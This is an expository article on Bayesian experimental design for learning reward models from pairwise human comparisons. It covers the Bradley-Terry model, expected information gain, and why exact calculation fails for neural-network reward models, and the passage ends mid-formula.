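# Bayesian experimental design for preference learning: why exact design is infeasible for non-linear reward models, and what is used instead

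## Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose which data to collect, given what is already known. In preference learning, the data are people's choices between two options. The aim is to use these choices to learn a reward model, a function with adjustable parameters that gives each option a score meant to match human preference. An option may be a text or a trajectory, which is a record of what a robot or game-playing program did over a period of time. Each choice takes someone's time, so it matters which pairs people see.

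Engineers use a reward model when they cannot write the goal down as a formula. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a higher score, so it needs a way to score whatever the system does. In Go, the rules provide the score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the helpfulness of an answer and the quality of a summary are much harder to put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer can score the robot with a simple function of its sensor readings, but training will often produce behaviour that scores well and is not what the designer wanted. A person cannot score every attempt by hand either, because training may need thousands of hours of experience.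 A reward model learns from a modest number of human judgments and then scores as many attempts as the training requires.

Those judgments are usually comparisons, because people find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator only had to pick the second answer. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores, and just as useful for learning. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer on average, so each experiment took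 between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Longer material, such as two pages of legal advice, takes much longer to compare. From here on, a query is a pair shown to a person, and its label is the person's answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Something has to connect scores with choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores:

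P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of option A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal scores, the person is equally likely to choose either. If one option scores 1 higher, the person chooses it with probability 0.73. This probability rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.98 for a difference of 4.

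*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The paper collects about two dozen derivations. One, from 1955, requires only that odds multiply: if people prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. When each option has a single strength, that requirement is enough to produce the formula. The older Thurstone model uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic function, and in practice the two fits are usually very similar. The choice of curve therefore matters less than the assumption that one number per option is enough, which rules out a population that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

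Real annotators also make mistakes on easy queries, and they differ from one another. Christiano and colleagues allowed for the mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in score. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a separate number for each annotator, which is larger for annotators whose choices follow the scores more closely.

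To fit a reward model, write θ for its parameters, wᵢ for the option that the person chose in query i, and lᵢ for the one that lost. The log-likelihood is

log L(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(r(wᵢ; θ) − r(lᵢ; θ))

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the labels people gave. Fitting the model means finding the θ that maximizes it. Suppose the model's reward for one answer is 1 higher than for the other. If the person prefers that answer, the label adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the sum. If the person prefers the other, it adds log 0.27, or −1.31, so fitting changes θ mainly to raise the probability of labels the model predicted badly.

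The sum depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that for language models, if both answers in each query respond to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt without changing the likelihood. We therefore can't learn from such labels whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also allows comparisons across prompts, which leave only one free constant, shared by all prompts. If a change in θ leaves every score difference the same, no choice of queries can provide information about it.

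### Prior, posterior and entropy

Maximum likelihood gives one best value of θ and leaves open how much other values deserve belief. The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to every value. The prior is that distribution before the data arrive, the posterior is the distribution afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior(θ) ∝ likelihood of the label given θ × prior(θ)

The sign ∝ means that we rescale the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to one. The prior and posterior represent "our states of knowledge" before and after the observation (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024, *Optimal experimental design*).

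For example, a very small reward model could score an answer as θ times its brevity, where θ is +1 if the reader likes short answers and −1 if the reader likes long ones.

- Prior: each value has probability 0.5.
- Likelihood: if one answer is a unit briefer than the other, the reader picks it with probability σ(1) = 0.73 when θ = +1, and 0.27 when θ = −1.
- Posterior: the reader picks the brief answer, and the probability of θ = +1 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second label of the same kind would raise it to 0.88.

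Shannon entropy measures the remaining uncertainty. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. Lecture notes from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia show that this formula follows, up to the choice of unit, from a few requirements on a continuous measure, chiefly that information is never negative and that it adds up over independent events. Entropy is the average information over all outcomes, H = −Σ p log₂ p. In the example, the prior has an entropy of 1 bit and the posterior has 0.84 bits, so the label removed 0.16 bits.

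A label has two possible values, so its entropy is at most one bit. The entropy is one bit when both answers are equally likely to be chosen, and 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. On average, a label cannot reduce uncertainty about θ by more than its entropy, so ten thousand labels provide at most ten thousand bits, and usually far fewer. The number depends on the queries. If the two answers had differed by three units of brevity instead of one, the same choice by the same reader would have removed 0.72 bits, four and a half times as much, for the same few seconds of work.

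Real parameters vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral and the entropy can be negative. A fall in entropy still measures the information gained from the data, but it does not always mean that the distribution is less spread out. Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, considers a distribution with two narrow, well-separated peaks. If the peaks become narrower while moving further apart, the entropy falls while the variance grows. Non-linear models can produce posteriors with several peaks, so for them "less uncertain" can mean either lower entropy or lower variance, and one can occur without the other.

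### Linear and non-linear reward models

A linear reward model scores an option by a weighted sum of fixed features:

r(x; θ) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … = θ · φ(x)

The features φ(x) are numbers that can be computed before any learning starts, and the weights θ are learned from the labels. The reward model is called linear because the score is linear in θ, even when the features are non-linear functions of the option x. For example, a linear reward model with one weight for length and another for length squared can give the highest scores to answers of medium length.

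Under this assumption, the score difference is θ · (φ(A) − φ(B)), and the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression, the textbook method for yes-or-no outcomes. The input for each query is the feature difference φ(A) − φ(B), which is a fixed list of numbers. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so a fitting procedure can't get stuck at a local peak below the global maximum.

Stanford's course book *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives an example from a driving simulator, where the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features and the weights are unknown. The simulated car drives erratically before any queries, follows its lane after 30, and avoids collisions after 70. Current work on language models also uses linear models. For example, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) treats the reward as linear in a feature representation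 of the prompt and the response.

In a neural network, the parameters sit inside non-linear functions. For example, take r(x; θ) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), where tanh is an S-shaped curve. The difference between two scores is θ₁(tanh(θ₂A) − tanh(θ₂B)). Because θ₂ appears inside the bracket, there is no fixed feature difference to use in a regression, and what a query measures depends on the parameters being learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. This is true of the loss function, but for a network those differences are non-linear in θ, so the convenient properties of ordinary logistic regression no longer hold.

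Researchers accept this because good features are hard to find. Christiano and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies that assumed the reward was linear in hand-coded features and that dealt with small discrete problems or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks to model the reward for Atari games, for which they had no hand-coded features, and for simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

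For language models, according to Liu and colleagues, engineers often replace a pretrained model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then train all the parameters together. This gives a non-linear reward model. If they freeze everything except the new layer, the reward model is linear. With LLaMA 7B, the frozen part outputs 4,096 features, so engineers have to learn only 4,096 weights from the labels.

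Even when the utility is linear, the Bayesian calculation is not exact. Stanford's *Action*, another chapter of the course book, notes that a logistic likelihood then gives a posterior that is not Gaussian and has no closed form.

### The query loop

Choosing queries is a repeated process. Shen and colleagues write it out as an algorithm, which starts from a few labelled comparisons, a pool of unlabelled queries and a selection rule, meaning any formula that scores candidate queries:

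1. Fit the reward model to the labels collected so far.
2. Score the queries in the pool with the selection rule.
3. Send the best ones to people, up to the budget for the round.
4. Add the new labels to the data and refit.

The pool is easy to fill because a language model can write as many answers as needed. A thousand prompts with ten answers each yield 45 pairs per prompt, or 45,000 queries. If annotators may also compare answers to different prompts, the same 10,000 answers form nearly 50 million pairs. People will label only a small fraction of these. The pool can also change from round to round. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the clips came from the agent being trained, so people saw different behaviour as the agent improved.

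Methods disagree mostly about step 2. One simple rule picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, while another picks those with the largest predicted difference in reward. Shen and colleagues argue against lopsided pairs by analogy with chess, where we learn little about either player's ability from a game between a world champion and a beginner. But a prediction of 0.5 may mean either that the model has not yet learned what the person wants or that the two answers are almost the same and the label will be essentially random.

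Christiano and colleagues tried to approximate the first of these. They trained several networks on resampled versions of the data and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and reported that it worsened performance in some tasks. They wrote that it would be ideal to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work.

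### Where experimental design comes from

The theory of experimental design is much older than reward models. According to Huan and colleagues, early twentieth-century work on it grew out of agricultural trials, for which Ronald Fisher and his collaborators developed principles such as balance and blocking. In 1943 Abraham Wald formally defined a design's efficiency and used the definition to explain why Latin squares, layouts in which each treatment appears once in every row and column, worked so well in agriculture. Jack Kiefer later named the competing criteria by letter, including D-optimality, which is based on the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the expected data distinguish nearby parameter values. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Dennis Lindley (1956) used Shannon's entropy to measure the information an experiment provides relative to a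 prior, for cases where the purpose is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he later included this idea in a general theory of design, in which information is one possible utility among others. The resulting criterion, expected information gain, was largely impossible to compute for decades.

Tarek uses an example from pharmacology to show which experiments the criterion favors. A patient takes a drug that the body clears well within 24 hours. The researcher does not know how fast the body absorbs and eliminates it, but the prior excludes high concentrations after 48 hours. Blood samples from the third day will be near zero whatever the rates are, so the posterior will look just like the prior. On the first day, different rates produce clearly different concentrations, so the researcher can use samples taken then to tell the rates apart.

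## Expected information gain, the measure of an ideal query

Lindley's criterion gives a query a score before anyone has answered it. Write H[θ] for the entropy of the current posterior, which already takes in every label so far. If a person's answer to query q is y, Bayes' rule gives a new posterior with entropy H[θ | y, q]. Nobody knows y in advance, but the current posterior gives each possible answer a probability, so we can average over the answers. The expected information gain (EIG) is the average fall in entropy:

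EIG(q) = H[θ] − Σ_y p(y | q) H[θ | y, q]

Here p(y | q), the predicted probability of answer y, is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the posterior. The ideal query is the one in the pool with the highest expected information gain.

The average matters because a single label can leave us less certain than before. Consider again the reward model that scores an answer as θ times its brevity, and suppose that earlier labels have raised the probability of θ = +1, a reader who likes short answers, to 0.9. The entropy is 0.47 bits. The next query offers two answers that differ by one unit of brevity. With probability 0.68 the reader picks the shorter one, and the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. With probability 0.32 the reader picks the longer one, the probability of θ = +1 drops to 0.77, and the entropy rises to 0.78 bits. The average entropy after the query is 0.41 bits, so the expected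 information gain is 0.06 bits. Expected information gain is never negative for any query.

### From parameters to labels

The score is hard to calculate directly from this definition. A pool of 45,000 queries with two possible answers each would require computing 90,000 hypothetical posteriors and the entropy of each. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) points out that θ often has many dimensions, which usually makes its entropy intractable. A grid over the parameters grows exponentially with their number, so ten values for each of 4,096 weights make 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ points. Estimates of entropy from samples of θ tend to be biased. If the unknown is a function with infinitely many parameters, the definition no longer works.

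Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the formula. Both entropies are averages of logarithms, so

EIG(q) = E[log p(θ | y, q) − log p(θ)]

where E averages over values of θ drawn from the current posterior and answers y drawn from the choice model for that θ. Bayes' rule says that p(θ | y, q) / p(θ) = p(y | θ, q) / p(y | q). Substituting this gives

EIG(q) = E[log p(y | θ, q) − log p(y | q)] = H[y | q] − E_θ H[y | θ, q]

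This expresses the same quantity in terms of the label's entropy. H[y | q] is the entropy of the predicted label, and the term after the minus sign is the entropy the label would still have if we knew θ, averaged over the posterior. The two forms are equal because the expected information gain is the mutual information between θ and the label, which is symmetric. On average, learning the label reduces our uncertainty about θ by as much as learning θ would reduce our uncertainty about the label. Houlsby and colleagues named the score Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it is high when individual values of θ give confident predictions that contradict one another.

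In the label form, each entropy is of an outcome with two possible values. If p is the probability of one answer, the entropy is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is easy to compute. This form also doesn't use hypothetical posteriors, so we need only one posterior per round to evaluate all 45,000 queries. We still need that posterior to average over θ, and for a neural network the average has to be estimated from samples.

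The two forms are equal when the probabilities are exact and consistent, but approximations can make them differ. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used expected information gain to choose a language model's questions in 20 Questions, with another language model answering. They tested two ways of getting the probabilities by prompting. In one version, they asked the model how likely each answer was for a given target and measured uncertainty over answers. In the other, they asked it for the target given an answer and measured uncertainty over targets. Measuring uncertainty over answers won more games for all six models on all three sets of targets, by 12 to 50 percentage points. The researchers advise measuring uncertainty in whichever space is simpler. For pairwise preferences, that is the space of labels, which has only two values.

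### Doubt about the model and noise in the answer

Suppose only three reward functions remain possible, all equally likely. The table compares four queries. The second column gives the probability that a person prefers the first option under each of the three functions. The next three columns are in bits, and the last gives the difference in reward between the two options, averaged over the three functions.

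| Query | Preference probabilities | Entropy of predicted label | Average entropy given θ | Expected information gain | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.314 | 0.299 | 0.015 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.922 | 0.081 | 0.841 | 1.5 |

For query A, the three probabilities average 0.5, so the predicted label has an entropy of one bit. If we knew which function was right, the entropy would be 0.469, 1 or 0.469 bits, depending on the function. The average is 0.646 bits, which is 0.354 bits lower. The original definition gives the same number. Three equally likely functions have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If the person picks the first option, Bayes' rule changes the functions' probabilities to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, which have an entropy of 1.231 bits.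 The other answer gives the same probabilities in reverse order, so the entropy falls by 0.354 bits either way.

The label of query B is just as unpredictable as that of query A, but for a different reason. Under all three functions, the person is equally likely to pick either option, so even a hundred labels for query B would leave the three functions equally likely. Query A is unpredictable partly because we do not know which function is right, and labels can settle that. Researchers call this doubt about the model epistemic uncertainty and the noise in the answer aleatoric uncertainty. Expected information gain is the total uncertainty about the label minus the aleatoric uncertainty.

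The same separation holds when the reward varies continuously. Houlsby and colleagues treated the reward as an unknown function f with a Gaussian-process prior, a standard probability distribution over functions. A person's choice between options u and v depends only on the difference f(u) − f(v), so a method for choosing single inputs to a classifier also works for pairs. Suppose that the posterior for this difference is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With Φ, the cumulative normal curve, in place of the logistic one, the score is approximately

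EIG ≈ h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²))) / √(σ² + C²)

where C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. If μ = 0, the predicted probability is 0.5 whatever the value of σ, but the expected information gain is 0.005 bits for σ = 0.1, 0.28 bits for σ = 1 and 0.67 bits for σ = 3. If σ = 1 and μ rises to 3, it drops from 0.28 to 0.04 bits. A good query therefore has a predicted difference close to zero and a wide margin of error around it.

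### Rules that use part of the formula

Entropy sampling picks the query whose predicted label has the highest entropy, so it keeps H[y | q] and drops the noise term. In the table, it ranks queries A and B joint first, ahead of query D, although D provides more than twice as much information as A, and B provides none.

Houlsby and colleagues explain that the rule is sound for the regression problems for which Sebastiani and Wynn proposed it in 2000, where the measurement noise is the same for every input. The noise term is then constant, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. In preference learning, the noise varies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is almost pure noise when the two rewards are close and almost free of noise when they are far apart. Houlsby and colleagues describe demonstrations in which "information-based" learning went wrong on classification problems by repeatedly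 querying points near the decision boundary, and they attribute this to the missing noise term.

Choudhury and colleagues compare two questions from a game of 20 Questions about a famous person. Asking whether the person is European splits the candidates evenly and has a clear answer for each, so its expected information gain is about 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, because the answer is nearly as hard to predict but would remain so even if we knew who the person was. In their experiments, the full formula beat entropy sampling for every model and every set of targets, by 13 percentage points on average. When they used the method to learn film preferences from simulated users, entropy sampling did no better than prompting the language model to ask something informative. Entropy sampling also saves no computation by dropping the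 noise term, because both terms use the same probabilities.

Another rule picks the pair with the largest predicted difference in reward, because people rarely label such pairs incorrectly. The rule would choose query C, where all three functions favor the first option by a wide margin. We can already predict the label with 94% confidence, and even the unlikely answer would do little to distinguish the functions, so the expected information gain is only 0.015 bits. Shen and colleagues' chess game between a champion and a beginner is a query of this kind.

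Researchers also use disagreement, the variance of the predictions across several sampled reward models. Christiano and colleagues tried this rule. Disagreement distinguishes query A from query B, because the variance for B is zero. It differs from information gain when one answer is much more likely than the other. Suppose that two equally likely reward functions give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 for one pair, and 0.89 and 0.99 for another. The variance is the same for both pairs, but the expected information gain is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.037 bits for the second. In the second pair, the less likely answer has a probability of 11% under one function and 1% under the other, so it is strong evidence if it comes up.

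Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared information gain, disagreement and entropy sampling on neural-network reward models, using 12 simulated control tasks, 60 queries per run, computer-generated labels and five ways of approximating the posterior. Information gain was the only rule that did about as well as random selection, or better, with all five, but how well it did depended on the approximation. Its advantage over random selection was statistically significant for three of the approximations, but not for the one the paper proposes (p = 0.077). With dropout, which approximates a posterior by switching off random parts of the network, it did slightly worse than random selection.

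There is also some evidence from people. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) questioned roughly 40 participants per condition about their taste in news for five minutes, then predicted which of two New York Times articles each would rather read. The same Bayesian model predicted better from responses to pairs chosen by expected information gain than from responses to pairs chosen by GPT-4.

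### Questions that people can answer easily

When a person answers the queries, the noise term measures how unsure they will be, averaged over the preferences they might have. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applies this to robots and argues against volume removal, a popular rule at the time, which picks the query expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. In the paper's example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to move, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal cuts the range in half, so the robot asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone can tell apart.

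If p is the predicted probability of the first option, the volume-removal score for a pair is 2p(1 − p). This depends only on the predicted label, so for pairs the rule ranks queries in the same order as entropy sampling. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical trajectories achieve the highest possible score, and concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best query usually got stuck before finding it. The expected information gain from comparing identical trajectories is zero, the lowest possible value.

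In simulations of four systems, including a car and a robot arm, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning of the reward than choosing them by volume removal. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions. Fifteen people then took part in two of the simulated tasks, and 12 in a task with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, participants also saw the behaviour that the robot had learned under each rule, and they preferred the result of information gain (p < 0.05).

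Expected information gain favors easy questions because it subtracts the noise in people's answers, so Bıyık and colleagues did not add a separate term for ease. This works only if the choice model describes people correctly, which they list as a limitation. In the Bradley-Terry model, a question is hard only when the rewards are close, but two pages of legal advice can be hard to compare even if one is much better. The model of human error also changes the scores. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the expected information gain of query D falls from 0.84 to 0.61 bits.

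*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and colleagues, 2026) found that queries can be made easier to answer by changes outside the information gain formula. Twelve people answered queries about how a robot arm should carry a cup of coffee. The robot chose all the queries by information gain, but in half of the conditions it also named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. People found those queries easier to answer (p = 0.002), and the robot recovered their reward more accurately.

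The paper also shows how much the score depends on the prior. People who demonstrate a task to a robot tend to neglect some features, and a prior fitted to their demonstrations can be wrong about those features. The robot then uses its first queries to correct the prior. Merker and colleagues made the prior flat for the neglected features without changing the selection formula. In simulation, this raised the reward after five queries by 13% on average. The largest gain in any setting was 31%, after four queries.

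### Is all information worth the same?

Entropy is one of many possible measures of value. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general framework, in which we assign a utility to each possible outcome and pick the design with the highest expected utility. The paper concentrates on expected information gain because it is the most common choice and typically performs best. Expected information gain also does not depend on how we parameterize the model. If we replace a parameter by its logarithm, the entropy of θ changes, but every query keeps the same score because the label form contains only probabilities of labels. Some summaries of the Fisher information matrix lack this property. When we ask queries one after another, the expected gains from each step add up to the expected gain from the whole sequence.

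Houlsby and colleagues give a more practical argument for expected information gain. The obvious alternative, choosing queries that reduce the expected loss from later decisions, often takes a lot of computation. We also may not know the loss in advance, or may want a model that does well under several losses. Reward models are often in this position because engineers collect the labels before training a system whose behaviour they have not yet seen.

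The objection to expected information gain is that it counts every bit of information about θ equally, useful or not. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) argues that many parameter values produce the same reward function, and many reward functions produce the same behaviour, so queries that distinguish between them can be wasteful. Information about a parameter that affects only a few trajectories also counts as much as information about one that affects nearly all of them.

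I find the point about behaviour stronger than the point about parameters.

If two values of θ give the same probability for every label, no answer can distinguish them, so the label form assigns no value to doing so. It can still waste queries on differences that affect the labels but not the use of the model. Suppose one reward function is twice another. They rank every pair of options the same way, but for a pair with a reward gap of 1 under one and 2 under the other, the preference probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88. If both functions are equally likely, the query has an expected information gain of 0.03 bits, even though distinguishing the functions changes no ranking.

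The waste can be much larger than that. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) give a Gaussian process example in which we want predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but observe the function further and further from that range. The information about the function grows without limit, while the information about those predictions shrinks to zero. They note that parameters and predictions are tightly coupled in linear models, so learning about one usually helps with the other, but that the coupling can be loose in neural networks. They also found that BALD's accuracy got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs and BALD tends to select them. This matters for preference learning, where a language model can easily enlarge the pool.

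We can define expected information gain for almost any unknown quantity, so one remedy is to replace θ with the predictions or decisions that matter. Whether this helps depends on what the reward model is for. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that has to act well, and notes that using information gain about the reward might lead it to seek precise values for states it already knows to avoid. The paper still recommends information gain about the reward when the reward itself is of interest, as in studies of animal behaviour or human preferences.

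## Why the exact calculation fails for a non-linear reward model

For a linear reward model with Gaussian noise, a one-line formula gives the exact expected information gain of a query. The formula no longer applies when people give choices instead of numbers. Good sampling methods can replace it for linear models, but they fail for neural networks. Some of the obstacles are proven, while others are computational demands that better algorithms or hardware could reduce.

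### A linear model with Gaussian noise

Suppose that people could state how much better one option is than another as a number, instead of only picking one. Write x = φ(A) − φ(B) for the feature difference of a query. A linear reward model then predicts the answer

y = θ · x + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance s². If the current posterior is a Gaussian with covariance matrix V, Bayes' rule multiplies one Gaussian-shaped function of θ by another, and the product is again a Gaussian. Its covariance is

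V′ = (V⁻¹ + xxᵀ/s²)⁻¹

Statisticians call a prior and a likelihood conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family as the prior, as it does here. The answer y moves the centre of the posterior but does not appear in V′. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance, so it falls by the same amount whatever the person answers:

EIG = ½ log₂(det V / det V′) = ½ log₂(1 + xᵀVx / s²)

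The quantity xᵀVx is the current variance of the predicted reward difference, so a query is informative when that variance is large compared with the noise.

For example, take a model with one weight for brevity and one for politeness. The weights are independent, each has variance 1, and s² is also 1. A query whose options differ by one unit of brevity has a gain of 0.5 bits. The answer halves the variance of the brevity weight, so asking again would gain only 0.29 bits, while a query about politeness would still gain 0.5 bits. None of these numbers depends on what people answer, so we could choose all the queries before anyone answers the first.

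The formula requires both a linear reward and Gaussian noise. Chen, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of differential entropy in Bayesian optimal experimental design*, study experiments with Gaussian noise in which the outcome depends non-linearly on the unknown. The entropy of the noise still has an exact formula, but the predicted outcome is no longer Gaussian, so they have to estimate its entropy numerically.

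### What changes when people only choose

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Each label multiplies it by a logistic function, σ(θ · x) or σ(−θ · x), and no conjugate prior keeps the result in a convenient family.

The drop in uncertainty now also depends on the answer. Suppose a model has a single weight, with a Gaussian prior of mean 2 and variance 1, and the feature difference is 1. The person picks the option we expect with probability 0.84, and the variance then falls to 0.90. If they pick the other option, it falls to 0.86. Planning all the queries in advance is therefore worse than choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers.

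The predicted probability of a label has no closed form either. Even if the posterior were Gaussian, so that the reward difference z had mean μ and variance v, we would need the integral

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ σ(z) N(z; μ, v) dz

which no combination of standard functions gives exactly. This is only an inconvenience. The integral runs over a single number, so a computer can evaluate it to ten decimal places almost instantly. The posterior is a bigger problem, because it is a function of all the weights at once.

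The usual way to handle such a distribution is to draw samples from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves θ by random steps, designed so that in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the logarithm of the posterior is concave, so the posterior has only one peak. *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* (Bandeira, Maillard et al., 2022) notes that researchers have proved, for several common samplers, that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the dimension when the log-posterior is concave.

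### Pólya-Gamma sampling

There is also a sampler made specially for logistic likelihoods. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, found a way to recover the convenience of Gaussian noise. Write ψ for the reward difference θ · x, and let y be 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 otherwise. Their identity, for one label, is

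e^(yψ) / (1 + e^ψ) = ½ e^((y − ½)ψ) ∫ e^(−ωψ²/2) p(ω) dω

The left-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label. The right-hand side is an average of Gaussian-shaped functions of ψ. Their widths depend on ω, a positive random number that follows what Polson and colleagues named the Pólya-Gamma distribution. If we knew ω for a label, we could treat the label as a numerical measurement of the reward difference, with value (y − ½)/ω and noise variance 1/ω, and the algebra for Gaussian noise would apply.

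We do not know ω, so the sampler draws it too. It alternates between two steps:

1. For each label i, draw ωᵢ from the Pólya-Gamma distribution PG(1, θ · xᵢ), using the current θ.
2. Draw a new θ from a Gaussian with covariance V = (XᵀΩX + B⁻¹)⁻¹ and mean V(Xᵀκ + B⁻¹b).

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the feature differences, Ω is the diagonal matrix of the ωᵢ, κᵢ is yᵢ − ½, and b and B are the mean and covariance of the prior. The average ω is 0.25 when the reward difference is 0 and 0.12 when it is 4, so a label contributes less to the precision of θ when the two rewards are far apart.

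In the long run, the draws of θ follow the true posterior, not an approximation to it. Polson and colleagues report a proof by Choi and Hobert that the sampler is uniformly ergodic, meaning it approaches the posterior at a geometric rate from any starting point. Because of this result, users can also estimate the error of averages over the draws. For the 4,096 weights of LLaMA 7B's last layer, the second step takes about 20 billion arithmetic operations, which a graphics processor can do in well under a second. So with a linear reward model, we can compute the expected information gain as accurately as we like, although we have no formula for it.

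### What a non-linear reward takes away

The identity holds for any ψ, including the difference between two outputs of a neural network. Given the ωᵢ, we can still treat each label as a noisy numerical measurement of a reward difference. But drawing θ from a Gaussian requires ψ to be linear in θ. For a network, the exponent is quadratic in ψ but a complicated function of θ, so there is no standard distribution to draw θ from. Pólya-Gamma sampling handles the binary labels by turning preference learning into regression with Gaussian noise, but the main obstacle remains, because regression with a network is non-linear.

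A non-linear reward can also give the posterior several peaks. In the model r(x; θ) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), the parameters (2, 1) and (−2, −1) define the same reward function, so with a symmetric prior every peak has a mirror image. A layer of ten such units has about 3.7 billion equivalent settings, because flipping the signs of both parameters in any unit or reordering the units leaves the reward unchanged. These copies do not affect the expected information gain, but they make the posterior average a poor summary, since a peak and its mirror image average to θ = (0, 0), which scores every option zero.

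Other peaks represent different reward functions that fit the labels about equally well. A good query has to distinguish between these functions, so an approximation that misses the other peaks will give wrong estimates of which queries are informative.

*Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová, 2023) extends the alternating scheme to networks by adding a little Gaussian noise before and after every activation function and treating all the values inside the network as further unknowns. Given those values, the weights of each layer follow a Gaussian, because a single layer is linear in its weights. On small models the sampler did about as well as the leading alternatives. However, it has to keep every internal value for every training example in memory, and the noise changes the model. If we reduce the noise to recover the original network, the unknowns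 determine one another more tightly, and the sampler's steps shrink towards zero.

### An average inside a logarithm

Suppose that we can draw θ from the posterior after all. There is still the label form of the gain to evaluate:

EIG(q) = E[log p(y | θ, q) − log p(y | q)]

The predicted probability p(y | q) is an average over θ, and its logarithm is averaged again in the expected information gain. For this reason, Rainforth and colleagues call the expected information gain "doubly-intractable" in their review of Bayesian experimental design.

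The obvious remedy is to use samples for both averages, which statisticians call nested Monte Carlo. Draw N values θₙ, simulate an answer yₙ for each, and use M fresh values of θ to estimate the predicted probability of that answer:

EIG(q) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [log p(yₙ | θₙ, q) − log((1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙₘ, q))]

The logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm curves downwards. The estimated gain is therefore too high on average, and a larger N does not correct it. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, show that under mild smoothness conditions the mean squared error is of order

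1/N + 1/M²

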